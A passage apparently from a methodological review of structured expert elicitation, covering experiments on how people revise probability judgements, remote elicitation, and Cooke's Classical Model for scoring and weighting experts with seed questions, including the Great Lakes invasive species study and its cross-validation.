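Experts often have to judge a population that differs from the one they know. In a second York experiment, students saw patients from two groups, with success rates of 35% and 65%. The lower-rate group made up 60%, 70% or 80% of the patients, depending on the version. Each student gave a distribution first for that mix and then for a half-and-half mix.

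The students adjusted well to the new mix and were about as accurate with the adjustment as without it. In the 80% version, the overall success rate was 41% for the mix they had seen and 50% for the new one. A student who ignored the change would have answered about 9 points too low, but the average answer for the new mix was about 3 points too high.

This was the easiest kind of extrapolation, though, because the students had watched both groups and needed only to reweight them. A doctor who has treated adults and must guess how children will respond has no such figures to reweight. The experiment was also small, with 72 students divided among three versions, so it could have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

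### Seeing other people's answers

Delphi and IDEA let experts revise their answers. One argument for this is that the least accurate experts will move furthest, which would pull the group's average towards the truth. Bojke and colleagues tested this by showing the students answers from an invented group. In one experiment each student saw a single summary curve, and in another each saw the separate curves of three people.

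| What the student saw | Students who revised |
|---|---|
| A group close to the student's own answer | 5 of 25 |
| A group that disagreed and was equally unsure | 13 of 24 |
| A group that disagreed and was surer | 14 of 23 |
| Three people who agreed with one another but not with the student | 18 of 34 |
| Three people who disagreed with one another | 9 of 38 |

People revised more when the group gave them more reason to, which seems sensible. But students with poor estimates were no more likely to revise than students with good ones, and they did not change their estimates by more. In the single-summary experiment, the invented group's estimate always lay in the direction of the right answer, so every move towards it helped. With a real panel, moving towards the group could make an estimate worse. The students also saw only curves, whereas experts in a Delphi can usually read one another's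 reasons.

The two sets of three people had the same linear pool, but in one set each person was unsure and their curves overlapped, while in the other each was confident and their curves stood apart. The nine students who revised after seeing the confident people contradict one another became surer, with standard deviations about 17% smaller on average. They had more reason to become less sure, because three confident people who disagree can't all be right. Nine students are too few to establish this effect, but a facilitator who displays everyone's curves should watch for it.

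Discussion had the opposite effect in a study with real experts. Singh, Sinner and colleagues (2017), in *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, interviewed specialists and local users of two New Zealand bays about threats to fisheries, aquaculture, recreation and biodiversity. Each expert scored the impact of a threat between 0 and 1, giving a range, a best estimate and their confidence in the range. At a workshop, the experts defended their views to one another and then scored the threats again in private. Among the 14 people who scored the threats both times, the best estimates moved closer together and the distributions became wider.

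The experts' estimates moved closer together after the workshop but did not become narrower. This is encouraging for methods that include a discussion, because groupthink would have narrowed them as well. Part of the convergence came from clearing up vocabulary, since some experts had blamed agriculture and others sedimentation when they meant the same soil washing into the bay. There was no comparison group that answered twice without a workshop, and nobody knows the true impacts, so the experts may have become better calibrated or just more hesitant.

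### Elicitation by email

Remote elicitation saves travel, but it leaves the expert without a facilitator. In *EXPLICIT*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues randomly assigned 18 British general practitioners (GPs) to answer either in a meeting or by email, using the same spreadsheet. They were asked to estimate how many of 100 patients with alcoholic fatty liver would stop or greatly reduce their drinking on a GP's advice alone. All eight doctors in the meeting group finished, compared with seven of the ten in the email group. Collecting the email answers took between three and eleven reminders over six weeks.

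The doctors who answered by email gave wider ranges than those in the meetings, averaging 47 percentage points compared with 38. Yet their pooled distribution was narrower, with a standard deviation of 15 points compared with 20, because their most likely values were closer together. With so few doctors, either difference could be due to chance. All seven email doctors rated their own grasp of statistics as "fair", while half of the others rated theirs as "good" or "very good".

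The true answer is unknown, so the trial cannot show which group was more accurate. One study of energy demand found that experts were less overconfident face to face than online, but a later comparison did not find this difference. A video call falls between the two, and Grigore and colleagues suggest it as a way to have a facilitator and still keep to the schedule.

### Whether overconfidence is partly an artefact

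O'Hagan suggests that researchers choosing almanac questions may unconsciously prefer quantities with surprising values, which would make even a well-calibrated person miss more often than she should. The selection would have to be severe to explain all the misses. If someone's 95% intervals contained 95% of ordinary quantities but only 40% of surprising ones, half of the questions would have to be surprising to bring the overall hit rate down to about 68%, close to the worst figure that O'Hagan mentions.

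The York game had no such selection, since a random process produced the results, yet the students still understated their uncertainty when the evidence was weak. Overconfidence therefore cannot be explained by the choice of questions alone. The same students overstated their uncertainty when the evidence was strong, so overconfidence is not a fixed trait either. Agencies turn to elicitation mainly when evidence is weak, so the weak-evidence results are probably the better guide for them.

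Some of O'Hagan's other explanations concern how questions are asked. People who give a best estimate first may then set an interval too close to it, and hardly anyone can judge a 5% chance directly. Better questions can reduce both problems. He also points out that experts may give narrow intervals to look knowledgeable, or wide ones if they fear the consequences of a mistake. Students answering questions about rivers in an experiment are under neither pressure.

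It is unclear whether experts state uncertainty better than students do. Weather forecasters, who learn within a day whether it rained, are well calibrated about the weather, but the skill does not carry over to other subjects. Most specialists rarely get such prompt feedback. Wintle and colleagues note that experts perform surprisingly poorly outside their own narrow field. In 1986 Mullin found that people were far more serious and cautious when answering technical questions inside their own field than outside it. An expert's score on questions outside their field may therefore underrate their judgement within it.

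The questions differ as well. A person can work out a rough distance to Mars from facts such as the length of a space flight, but a nurse asked what share of wounds heal within six months has to generalise from the patients she happened to see. The York game imitates that kind of learning, so its students are a reasonable model for one skill, turning observations into a distribution. The game leaves out published studies, colleagues and the consequences of being wrong.

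### Which steps have experiments behind them

Bojke and colleagues reviewed 16 elicitation guidelines and found little empirical evidence for almost all of the choices the guidelines recommend. The best-supported steps are those that make an expert consider more possibilities.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Asking for the lower limit, upper limit and median separately | Experiments, mostly with students |
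| Asking how sure the expert is of the range, and allowing changes | Experiments, including one with ecologists and epidemiologists |
| Keeping unnecessary numbers out of the question | Repeated demonstrations of anchoring |
| Asking for the limits before the median | Mainly practice; medians that people produce themselves seem to do less harm than numbers from outside |
| Choosing quartiles or roulette | Conflicting experiments |
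| Discussion or feedback, then revision | Experiments on how people revise, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Meeting face to face | Conflicting and very small comparisons |
| Evidence dossier | Inference from the availability effect |
| Five to ten experts, a pilot, written reasons | Agreement among guidelines |

*Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reports that health researchers usually justified their question format by citing a pilot, earlier use or ease for experts. These are good practical reasons when the formats perform about equally, but they are not evidence of accuracy.

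The evidence that training helps is mixed. Warning people that their intervals tend to be too narrow does little to reduce overconfidence. Petroleum engineering students became less overconfident when they were taught why this happens and how to look for reasons their limits might be wrong, but the training did not eliminate their anchoring.

It is unclear whether instructions alone helped in an experiment in Medellín, because the reported figures are inconsistent. Barrera-Causil, Correa and Marmolejo-Ramos (2019), in *Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions*, showed 59 students a rapid sequence of ones, twos and pictures and asked what percentage were ones. Students who had received instructions about the elicitation answered 30% on average, and the others 42%. The paper gives the true value as 23%, which would favour the instructed group. But it also describes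 the sequence as ten ones, ten twos and six pictures, which would make 38% of the items ones and 23% pictures. If that description is right, the students without instructions were closer on average.

Repeated feedback on people's own judgements improves both their accuracy and their calibration, and the evidence for it is stronger than for warnings or instructions. A facilitator can give experts this feedback before the real questions by asking them practice questions from their field and then showing them the true values. Such questions are hard to find in health care, particularly for a panel that mixes surgeons, nurses and epidemiologists.

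## Testing experts with questions whose answers are known

Practice questions with known answers show experts how well they judge uncertainty. Cooke's Classical Model also uses such questions, called seed questions, to decide how much weight to give each expert's answers to the target questions. For each quantity, experts give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and some studies also ask for the 25% and 75% quantiles. In a typical study, according to Cooke and Goossens, the experts first meet to discuss the issues and practise on about five seed questions. Each expert then answers the real questions alone with an interviewer, in a session of no more than half a day.

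The method is named after classical statistics, in which researchers test a hypothesis against data. Here each expert's stated probabilities are the hypothesis, and the true answers to the seed questions are the data.

### Scoring accuracy

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, start with a simple case. An expert gives 90% intervals for ten quantities, and three of the true values fall outside. If her probabilities are right, she should expect one miss. The chance of three or more is

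1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 = 0.07,

where the subtracted numbers are the chances of zero, one and two misses. A good expert would therefore do this badly 7% of the time through bad luck. The chance of four or more misses is 0.01, and of five or more 0.002. Statisticians call such a probability a p-value. The Classical Model uses a p-value as the accuracy score, which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

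The full score also takes account of the median. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, to which every expert gives the probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let N be the number of seed questions and sᵢ the share of true values that fall in bin i. The relative information

I(s | p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

is zero when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the true values fall into the bins independently, then for large N the quantity 2N·I(s | p) follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. The accuracy score is the probability that a chi-square variable is at least as large as the value the analyst calculated.

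Suppose ten of the drives that Anna and Ben judged serve as seed questions. Anna gave the same wide interval every time, and Ben gave intervals five minutes wide.

| | Below 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above 95% point | 2N·I | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Anna's statistic is 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] = 20 × 0.0444 = 0.89. Ben's is 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)] = 20 × 0.751 = 15.0. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as Ben about twice in a thousand attempts.

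Anna's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten questions, because a perfect match would need half a true value in each outer bin. An expert needs at least 20 questions to score 1. The chi-square distribution is also only a rough approximation for so few questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, simulated the statistic for perfectly calibrated experts and found that its distribution was still quite far from a chi-square with ten questions but practically the same with 100.

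### Scoring informativeness

To score informativeness, the analyst turns each expert's three quantiles into a full distribution and compares it with a baseline that represents ignorance. The baseline is usually a flat distribution over a range that covers every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, plus 10% at each end. The expert's distribution spreads the probability evenly within each bin. This assumes as little as possible beyond the three quantiles, unlike the curves that MATCH and SHELF fit, but it gives zero probability to any value outside the range.

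The information score for one question is

Σ fₖ ln(fₖ / rₖ),

where fₖ is the probability in bin k, again 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and rₖ is the share of the range that the bin covers. Suppose Anna's quantiles for one drive are 20, 45 and 90 minutes, Ben's are 40, 42 and 45, and the drive takes 48. The range runs from 20 to 90, which becomes 13 to 97 with the extra 10%. Ben's two middle bins hold 90% of his probability and cover only 5 of the 84 minutes, so his score is 2.24. Anna's is 0.06.

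An expert's information score on a question depends on who else is on the panel. Without Anna, the range would shrink to about 39 to 49 minutes and Ben's score would fall to 0.38, even though his answers were the same. Analysts therefore can't compare information scores between studies. The score also depends on more than the width of an expert's interval. Hanea and Nane calculate that, on a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who gives the quantiles 15, 17 and 75 scores nearly the same as one who gives 40, 50 and 60, because the first expert puts almost half of the probability between 15 and 17.

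### From scores to weights

The analyst averages each expert's information scores over the seed questions and multiplies the average by the expert's accuracy score. The products set the experts' weights in a linear pool. Suppose Anna and Ben have the same information scores on all ten drives, and a third colleague, Eva, matches Anna's accuracy with 15-minute intervals such as 38, 45 and 53.

| Expert | Accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
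|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.047 | 4% |
| Ben | 0.002 | 2.24 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Eva | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.04 | 95% |

Ben's information score is forty times Anna's, yet he gets less than a tenth of her weight. Cooke designed the product of accuracy and information so that narrow intervals wouldn't make up for poor accuracy. Accuracy scores in a panel typically differ by several orders of magnitude, but information scores differ only by a factor of about three, so information mainly separates experts who are about equally accurate.

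An expert whose accuracy score is below a cutoff α gets no weight, however informative the answers are. Without a positive cutoff, the product would not be a proper scoring rule, even in the long run, but the theory doesn't determine how high the cutoff should be. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the usual solution of trying the possible cutoffs and keeping the best. The software sets α at each expert's accuracy score in turn, pools the remaining experts, and scores the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. It keeps the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information.

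This typically gives weight to only one or two experts, as Cooke (2022) notes in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. He writes that the analyst can instead fix α at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight. Willy Aspinall, who has run many of the studies, prefers to include everyone. Cooke thinks this is not really consistent with the theory but says it has worked well in practice.

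An analyst could ignore the individual scores and have a computer search for the weights that give the best pooled distribution. Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data and found that the weights often didn't reflect how well each expert had done. An inaccurate expert can get a large weight because his errors cancel someone else's. Experts would find such weights arbitrary, and some might adjust their answers to influence the result.

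With global weights, an expert's weight is the same for every question. Item weights use the expert's information score for each question instead of the average. If Ben widened his interval to 40 minutes on a snowy day, his weight would fall somewhat for that drive only. Item weights help if experts can tell which questions they know less about, and Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that they get better at this with training.

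Most analysts do the calculations with Excalibur, a free program from Delft that Lighttwist Software now maintains. It doesn't accept natural limits such as 0 and 100%, so the analyst has to trim impossible values by hand. Anduryl, a newer open-source program in Python, implements the same method.

### Invasive species in the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke's main example of the Classical Model, which follows a 2012 study by Rothlisberger and colleagues, concerns species introduced to the Great Lakes by shipping. Ocean-going ships have been able to reach the lakes through the St. Lawrence Seaway since 1959, and they brought in zebra mussels and dozens of other foreign species. Economists can easily calculate what the route saves in transport costs, but nobody can observe what the lakes would have been like without those species.

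Nine experts from universities, consulting firms and government assessed 13 seed quantities and 41 target quantities. One seed question asked for the total weight, in pounds, of the 2006 commercial catch on the American side of Lake Erie. It could serve as a seed because the team interviewed the experts in October 2007, before the government had published the 2006 figures. A target question asked how many pounds would have been landed that year if the ship-borne species had never arrived.

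| Expert or pool | Accuracy | Information on the targets | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 6 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Expert 2 | 0.097 | 1.01 | 35% |
| Expert 5 | 0.0007 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Five others | 0.0001 or less | 0.80 to 1.52 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | about 0.000000002 | 2.34 | 0 |
| Pool with equal weights | 0.044 | 0.28 | |
| Pool with performance weights | 0.93 | 0.42 | |

The most accurate expert gave the least concentrated distributions on the panel, and the least accurate gave the most concentrated. The choice of cutoff hardly mattered, because Expert 5, the highest scorer of the seven experts who got no weight, scored less than a hundredth as high as Expert 2. A cutoff of 0.05 or 0.01 would have kept the same two people. Even without a cutoff, the seven would have shared less than 1% of the weight, compared with 78% under equal weights.

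The performance-weighted pool scored 0.93, the highest score possible on 13 questions. But the team had used the same questions to choose the weights, so a good score was likely.

Using this pool, Rothlisberger and colleagues estimated a median loss to the US of $138 million a year, the sum of the medians for sport fishing ($106 million), clearing organisms from water intakes ($27 million) and commercial fishing ($5.3 million). A sum of medians need not equal the median of the total when the distributions are lopsided, and the distribution for sport fishing had a very long tail, with a 5% chance of a loss above $800 million. The team left out wildlife watching because the experts were too uncertain about it.

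Weighting the experts equally would have given similar medians, with 90% intervals 34% wider on average, so the scoring mattered less for the headline figure than for statements about extreme losses. Those statements probably depended as much on the team's assumption that each quantity with the invaders was independent of the same quantity without them. An expert who overestimates the actual catch will probably overestimate the hypothetical one too, and the team acknowledged that assuming independence made the ranges too wide. About 40% of the distribution for sport fishing implied no loss or a gain, although the experts almost never thought the lakes were better off with the invaders.

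The team then compared the damage with the benefits of the Seaway. If losses kept growing at their past rate, preventing new invasions would save $1.45 billion over fifty years, at a discount rate of 3%. Ocean shipping would save $1.41 billion in transport costs over the same period. Closing the Seaway to ocean-going ships would take 49 years to pay off, so cheaper measures, such as exchanging ballast water at sea, look more attractive.

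### Choosing seed questions

The value of the weights depends on the quality of the seed questions. Cooke and Goossens recommend asking whether an expert who was confidently wrong on the seed questions should have as much influence on the target questions as one who was accurate and informative. If the client thinks the seed scores are irrelevant to how much influence each expert should have, the weights have no basis.

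Almanac questions are unsuitable for testing experts. The population of Venice, for example, is easy to look up, and knowing it isn't evidence of expertise in fisheries. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found in 1988 that experts did no better than non-experts on general-knowledge questions, and that experts' scores on these questions didn't predict their performance in their own field.

Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by subject and by timing. The best ones share a subject with the targets and have answers that don't exist yet. For example, if the target is the share of unvaccinated children in Europe in 2030, the analyst can ask in November about figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. The next best source is unpublished records, such as a health agency's confidential reports of past Salmonella outbreaks in the provinces that the targets concern.

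Sometimes the only data available for seed questions come from a neighbouring subject. One panel had to judge how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect, so the panel's seed questions dealt with other pairs of parasite and oyster. Questions about past data from a neighbouring subject are a last resort, and nobody yet knows how well experts' skill in one subject carries over to another.

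A good seed question requires the same kind of reasoning as the target questions and can't be answered from memory. A question from the right field can still be useless. In an early study of space debris, the seed questions asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts didn't know the yearly figures and assumed steady growth, but the actual numbers varied almost at random. Their scores mostly reflected this shared mistake and were little help in identifying who could best predict the debris of the next ten years.

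The test questions should also have the same format as the questions the panel will answer, because two studies found that people who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging the links between quantities. The analyst has to keep the answers out of the evidence dossier and, if the answers already exist somewhere, stay with the expert during the test. Specialists who help write the questions can't serve on the panel.

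Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 when there are no more than 35 target questions and the workshop lasts at least a day. More seed questions make the scores more reliable, but they also tire the experts before they reach the target questions.

The Great Lakes questions meet most of these standards, because they concerned the same fisheries and nobody could look up the answers. But they tested only half of what the experts had to judge. Someone who follows catch statistics closely could do well on the 2006 figures but have no special insight into what the lakes would be like without zebra mussels. No seed question could test that insight, because nobody can measure the lakes without the invaders. For sport fishing on Lake Superior, where the experts disagreed widely, the team had no reliable seed question and left the estimate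 out of the total.

### Whether a p-value makes a good grade

The Classical Model uses a p-value as an expert's calibration score, so an expert who scores 0.8 gets twice the weight of an equally informative one who scores 0.4. Researchers testing a hypothesis would normally treat those two p-values alike, because neither gives a reason to reject it.

Hanea and Nane give an example in which such a difference means little. Two experts give identical answers to ten questions, except that one gets four of the medians exactly right. The software counts a true value equal to the median as lying below it, so her bin counts are (1, 6, 2, 1) and she scores 0.39. The other expert's counts are (1, 4, 4, 1), and he scores 0.83. They conclude that analysts shouldn't give much weight to differences between scores when both are well above 0.05.

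Cooke replies that the model doesn't reject anyone and uses the p-value as a familiar measure of how well the data support an expert's probabilities. He accepts that ten questions reveal only large differences between experts, but defends ten as a compromise because the differences within a panel are usually large. The Great Lakes scores support choosing Experts 2 and 6, who were far ahead of the rest, but don't justify much confidence in the 65–35 split between them. Cooke reports that dropping one of ten seed questions often changes a pool's accuracy score by a factor of two or three.

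The smallest scores also need caution because the p-value assumes that the true values fall into the bins independently. According to *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, the assumption is deliberate, because the analyst wants experts who don't need to learn from their misses. But the Great Lakes seed questions all concerned the same year. If bad weather had kept anglers at home on every lake, an expert who hadn't expected it would have missed several questions because of one mistake. A score of two in a billion therefore probably exaggerates how badly Expert 9 did.

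The p-value also covers all the seed questions at once, whereas the quadratic rule scores each answer separately. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts a positive reason to be honest about each quantity. Cooke's theory guarantees this only for the whole set of answers and in the long run. To look calibrated, an expert could give eight absurdly wide intervals and two deliberately wrong ones, although she would lose most of her information score.

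Cooke argues that question-by-question scores are worse than the accuracy score for weighting experts. Suppose an expert gives a probability of one half for heads on each of 100 tosses, and all 100 come up heads. The expert's total under the quadratic rule is the same as for 50 heads and 50 tails, so it doesn't show that the coin is biased, but the accuracy score would.

Cooke's other example is less convincing. Two forecasters each give 1,000 daily probabilities of rain, spread evenly from 5% to 95%. The first is perfectly calibrated. With the second, it always rains when he gives a probability above 50% and never when he gives one below. The quadratic rule prefers the second forecaster, by 0.835 to 0.665, but Cooke warns against basing decisions on that forecaster's probabilities. Yet someone who took an umbrella whenever the forecast was above 50% would choose correctly every day with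 the second forecaster and wrongly on a quarter of days with the first. The second forecaster knows far more about the weather but understates how much he knows. The Classical Model would give him almost no weight, so an analyst who relies on its accuracy score can discard knowledge that could have been recovered by adjusting his probabilities.

### Experts with no weight

Clients often ask how anyone can justify inviting nine experts and giving seven of them zero weight. Cooke and Goossens answer that "zero weight does not mean zero value". The weighted experts have usually already contributed what a zero-weight expert knows, so including that expert would only add noise. The expert's reasons stay in the written record. The full panel also protects the result against the loss of any one member, and the analyst checks this by removing the experts one at a time and recalculating.

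An expert with zero weight also helps set the range for each question. Hanea and Nane describe a study of ice sheets and sea level in which only two experts had weight. Removing a third, whose weight was zero, cut the pool's accuracy score from 0.7 to 0.3. This shows that he influenced the result, but not that his influence was good. His extreme answers had stretched the range, which changed the tails of the other experts' distributions.

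The claim that others had already contributed the same knowledge is reasonable for an expert who scored 0.3 and lost out to one who scored 0.6. It fits the Great Lakes study less well, because the seven experts there had no weight after the published figures contradicted their stated probabilities. They may still have understood the ecology better than Experts 2 and 6, since the score measures how well people state their uncertainty, and a specialist can be poor at that. Their explanations of how the invaders damage fisheries may be worth more than their quantiles.

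Cooke's more fundamental defence is that the experts and the client accept the method before anyone knows the result. Someone who then wants to withdraw has to show that the method breaks a requirement of science, such as openness to review or testing against data. Disliking the answer isn't enough. A client who prefers equal weights may use them if that pool's accuracy is acceptable. In the Great Lakes study, the equal-weight pool's accuracy was 0.044, just below the conventional limit of 0.05.

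The method helps little when the whole panel does badly. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, the best of the four experts scored about 0.0001, and so did both pools. Cooke and Goossens found no satisfactory explanation and attributed the scores to a small panel and bad luck. In such a case, the cutoff can give all the weight to the least bad expert. Hanea and Nane think equal weights are a much better choice there.

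## Whether test scores predict performance on other questions

Performance weights improve an answer only if the experts who do well on the seed questions also do better on other questions. Analysts can seldom check this on the target questions, because the true values rarely become known. They did in only two of the 45 studies in the Delft database that Cooke and Goossens published. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the seed questions, which have known answers and now number well over a thousand.

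### The record on the same questions

Analysts completed 33 more Classical Model studies between 2006 and March 2015, most of them with ten seed questions. Of the 320 experts whom Colson and Cooke scored in *Expert Elicitation*, only 87 (27%) had an accuracy score above 0.05. If all had been perfectly calibrated, about 95% would have. About a third scored below 0.0001. A low score means that an expert's probabilities didn't match the facts, which can happen because the medians were biased or the intervals were too narrow. In about a fifth of the studies, nobody on the panel scored above 0.05.

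The performance-weighted pool had a better combined score (accuracy times information) than the equal-weight pool in 31 of the 33 studies. It was more accurate in 26 and more informative in 32. But the software had picked the cutoff that gave the best score on the same questions used for this comparison, which favoured performance weighting.

The collection also leaves out a large World Health Organization study of food-borne disease because its 134 panels, drawn from 72 experts, overlapped and so weren't independent. Those experts answered remotely and did worse than the panels in the collection.

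### Leaving out one question at a time

In 2008, Clemen tested how well the weights worked on questions that had not been used to calculate them. He removed one seed question, recalculated the weights from the rest, predicted the missing answer, and repeated this for every question. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test to 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weighting, but when they extended it to 40 studies they found no significant advantage. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, note that many of Lin and Cheng's scores differ widely from those in the original studies, so a programming error is possible.

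Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replies that the leave-one-out test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts did equally well, so they get equal weights and the pool gives heads 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool's probability of heads rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, leaving 0.32 for the removed tail. If a head is removed instead, it also gets 0.32. Over all ten tosses, performance weighting therefore gives the results (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of the probability that equal weighting gives them.

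The example is weaker evidence than it seems because it fixes the result at exactly five heads. If the coin had come up heads eight times, the leave-one-out test would have favoured performance weighting by a factor of about seven. For a score that is the sum of the scores on each question, the two kinds of error cancel on average. They may not cancel for the Classical Model's accuracy score, which is calculated from the whole set of questions at once, so Cooke's objection still has some merit.

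He also objects that the leave-one-out test predicts each omitted question with a differently weighted pool of experts. In a study of how radioactive plumes spread, removing one of the 23 seed questions could change one expert's weight from 77% to 41% or 100%. Such large changes are a good reason to distrust both the test and the original 77% weight.

### Holding back a share of the questions

Cross-validation sets the weights on some questions, the training set, and tests them on the rest. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues did this for every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting did better in 45. Colson and Cooke applied a corrected version of the same program to the 33 newer studies.

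An out-of-sample validity index summarises each study. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training. For each choice, the program calculates weights from the eight questions, then scores the performance-weighted and equal-weight pools on the other two. The index is the performance-weighted pool's average combined score divided by the equal-weight pool's, so a value above 1 favours performance weighting. It was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur about one time in a thousand.

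These figures from Colson and Cooke show that the size of the advantage depends on the split. The typical ratio is a geometric mean over the studies.

| Share of questions used to set the weights | Studies in which performance weighting won | Typical ratio of combined scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19 of 33 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 22 of 33 | 1.28 |
| 80% | 26 of 33 | 1.44 |
| All, tested on the same questions | 32 of 33 | 3.36 |

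Most of the apparent gain from performance weighting over equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights disappears on new questions. The remaining gain comes entirely from narrower distributions. At the 80% split, the performance-weighted pool was about twice as informative as the equal-weight pool, but its accuracy score was only about three-quarters as high.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the collection to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. The index was above 1 in 42 of the studies, and its typical value was 1.63. The average accuracy score on held-back questions was 0.43 for performance weighting and 0.54 for equal weighting.

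### What two questions can reveal

Two test questions are very few to judge accuracy by. A pool scores 0.94 if the two true values fall inside its 90% interval on opposite sides of the median, 0.36 if they fall inside on the same side, and 0.19 if one falls outside. So chance alone can cut a perfectly calibrated pool's score by more than half.

A short test also punishes overconfidence lightly. The ten-question averages below come from Cooke's simulations, and the two-question averages follow from the same assumptions.

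| How often the 90% intervals contain the true value | Average accuracy score, 2 questions | Average accuracy score, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.13 |

Suppose a pool in the bottom row is twice as informative as a pool in the top row. Its combined score would be higher on two questions (0.66 against 0.56) but lower on ten (0.26 against 0.44). The index can therefore reward a badly overconfident pool for being narrow. The performance-weighted pools in the 49 studies seem to have been somewhat overconfident, but probably not that badly, since their average of 0.43 lies between the lower two rows. The equal-weight pools, at 0.54, were close to the top row.

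Colson and Cooke chose to train on 80% of the seed questions because, in a study with ten, weights from eight questions are steadier and closer to those the study actually used. In 2013 Cooke had recommended a small training set that leaves at least eight questions for the test. Both arguments are sound, but ten questions are too few to follow both recommendations.

Eggstaff's comparison of medians doesn't use the accuracy score. In 74% of 75 million predictions of held-back answers, the median of the performance-weighted pool was closer to the truth than that of the equal-weight pool. The predictions overlap heavily because they all come from 62 studies, so they are weaker evidence than 75 million independent predictions would be. But the result suggests that the seed questions identify people who know more, as well as people who give narrower intervals.

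### Where the weights fail

The averages include studies in which performance weighting did badly. In the San Diego study, the performance-weighted pool scored 1.7 times as high as the equal-weight pool on the questions used to set the weights, but less than half as high on held-back ones. The Great Lakes study of invasive species had one of the largest gains on the questions used to set the weights, a factor of about 14, but its index on held-back questions was 1.02, almost no gain. Part of that drop arose because a short test can't show how inaccurate the equal-weight pool was. When the weights came from about a tenth of the questions and the test used the rest, the ratio was 2.2.

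The accuracy of the best expert predicted which studies would have a high index, but the number of experts, the number of seed questions and the style of interview did not. In the 49 studies, the typical index was 2.0 where one expert received all the weight and 1.4 elsewhere. Performance weighting works by finding a good expert, so it helps little when a panel doesn't have one.

Cross-validation also tests the method rather than any particular set of weights. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which allow 560 different training sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight from at least one of these sets, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 in some sets to 1 in others. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the index compares equal weighting with a "swarm" of pools that only loosely resemble the one in the full study. An analyst who finds such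 instability has good reason to spread the weight over more experts.

### How many questions it takes to tell experts apart

Cooke's simulations also show that, with ten questions, an expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 60% of the time still has a 46% chance of scoring above 0.05 and a 14% chance of outscoring a perfectly calibrated colleague. Even with 50 questions, scores can't reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose intervals contain the truth 80% of the time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

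Cooke defended using ten questions on the grounds that differences within real panels are usually much larger than this, and the 33 studies support him. The best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's, so ten questions are enough to avoid giving the two equal weight.

Dharmarathne (2020), in *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments*, shows that the Classical Model can give high weights to poorly calibrated experts, and proposes replacing its calibration test with an equivalence test. In the current test, a high p-value may mean only that there are too few data to show that an expert's probabilities are wrong, whereas an equivalence test requires positive evidence that the probabilities are nearly right. Dharmarathne also treats the weights as uncertain estimates and shrinks them, which makes them less erratic.

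### Whether experts differ by more than luck

If the differences in a panel's scores were only luck, no number of seed questions would make the weights useful. Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, call this the random expert hypothesis and test it by shuffling the experts' answers. With 15 experts and ten questions, for example, the program deals the 15 answers to each question at random to 15 imaginary experts. If the real experts are equally skilled, the imaginary panel's scores should look much like the real panel's. If some experts are consistently good and others consistently bad, shuffling makes very good and very bad scores rarer.

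Cooke and colleagues shuffled each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy was above the 95th percentile of its shuffled versions in 20 studies, where two or three would be expected by chance. It was above the median of the shuffled versions in 42. They estimate that the random expert hypothesis might hold in about a fifth of the studies.

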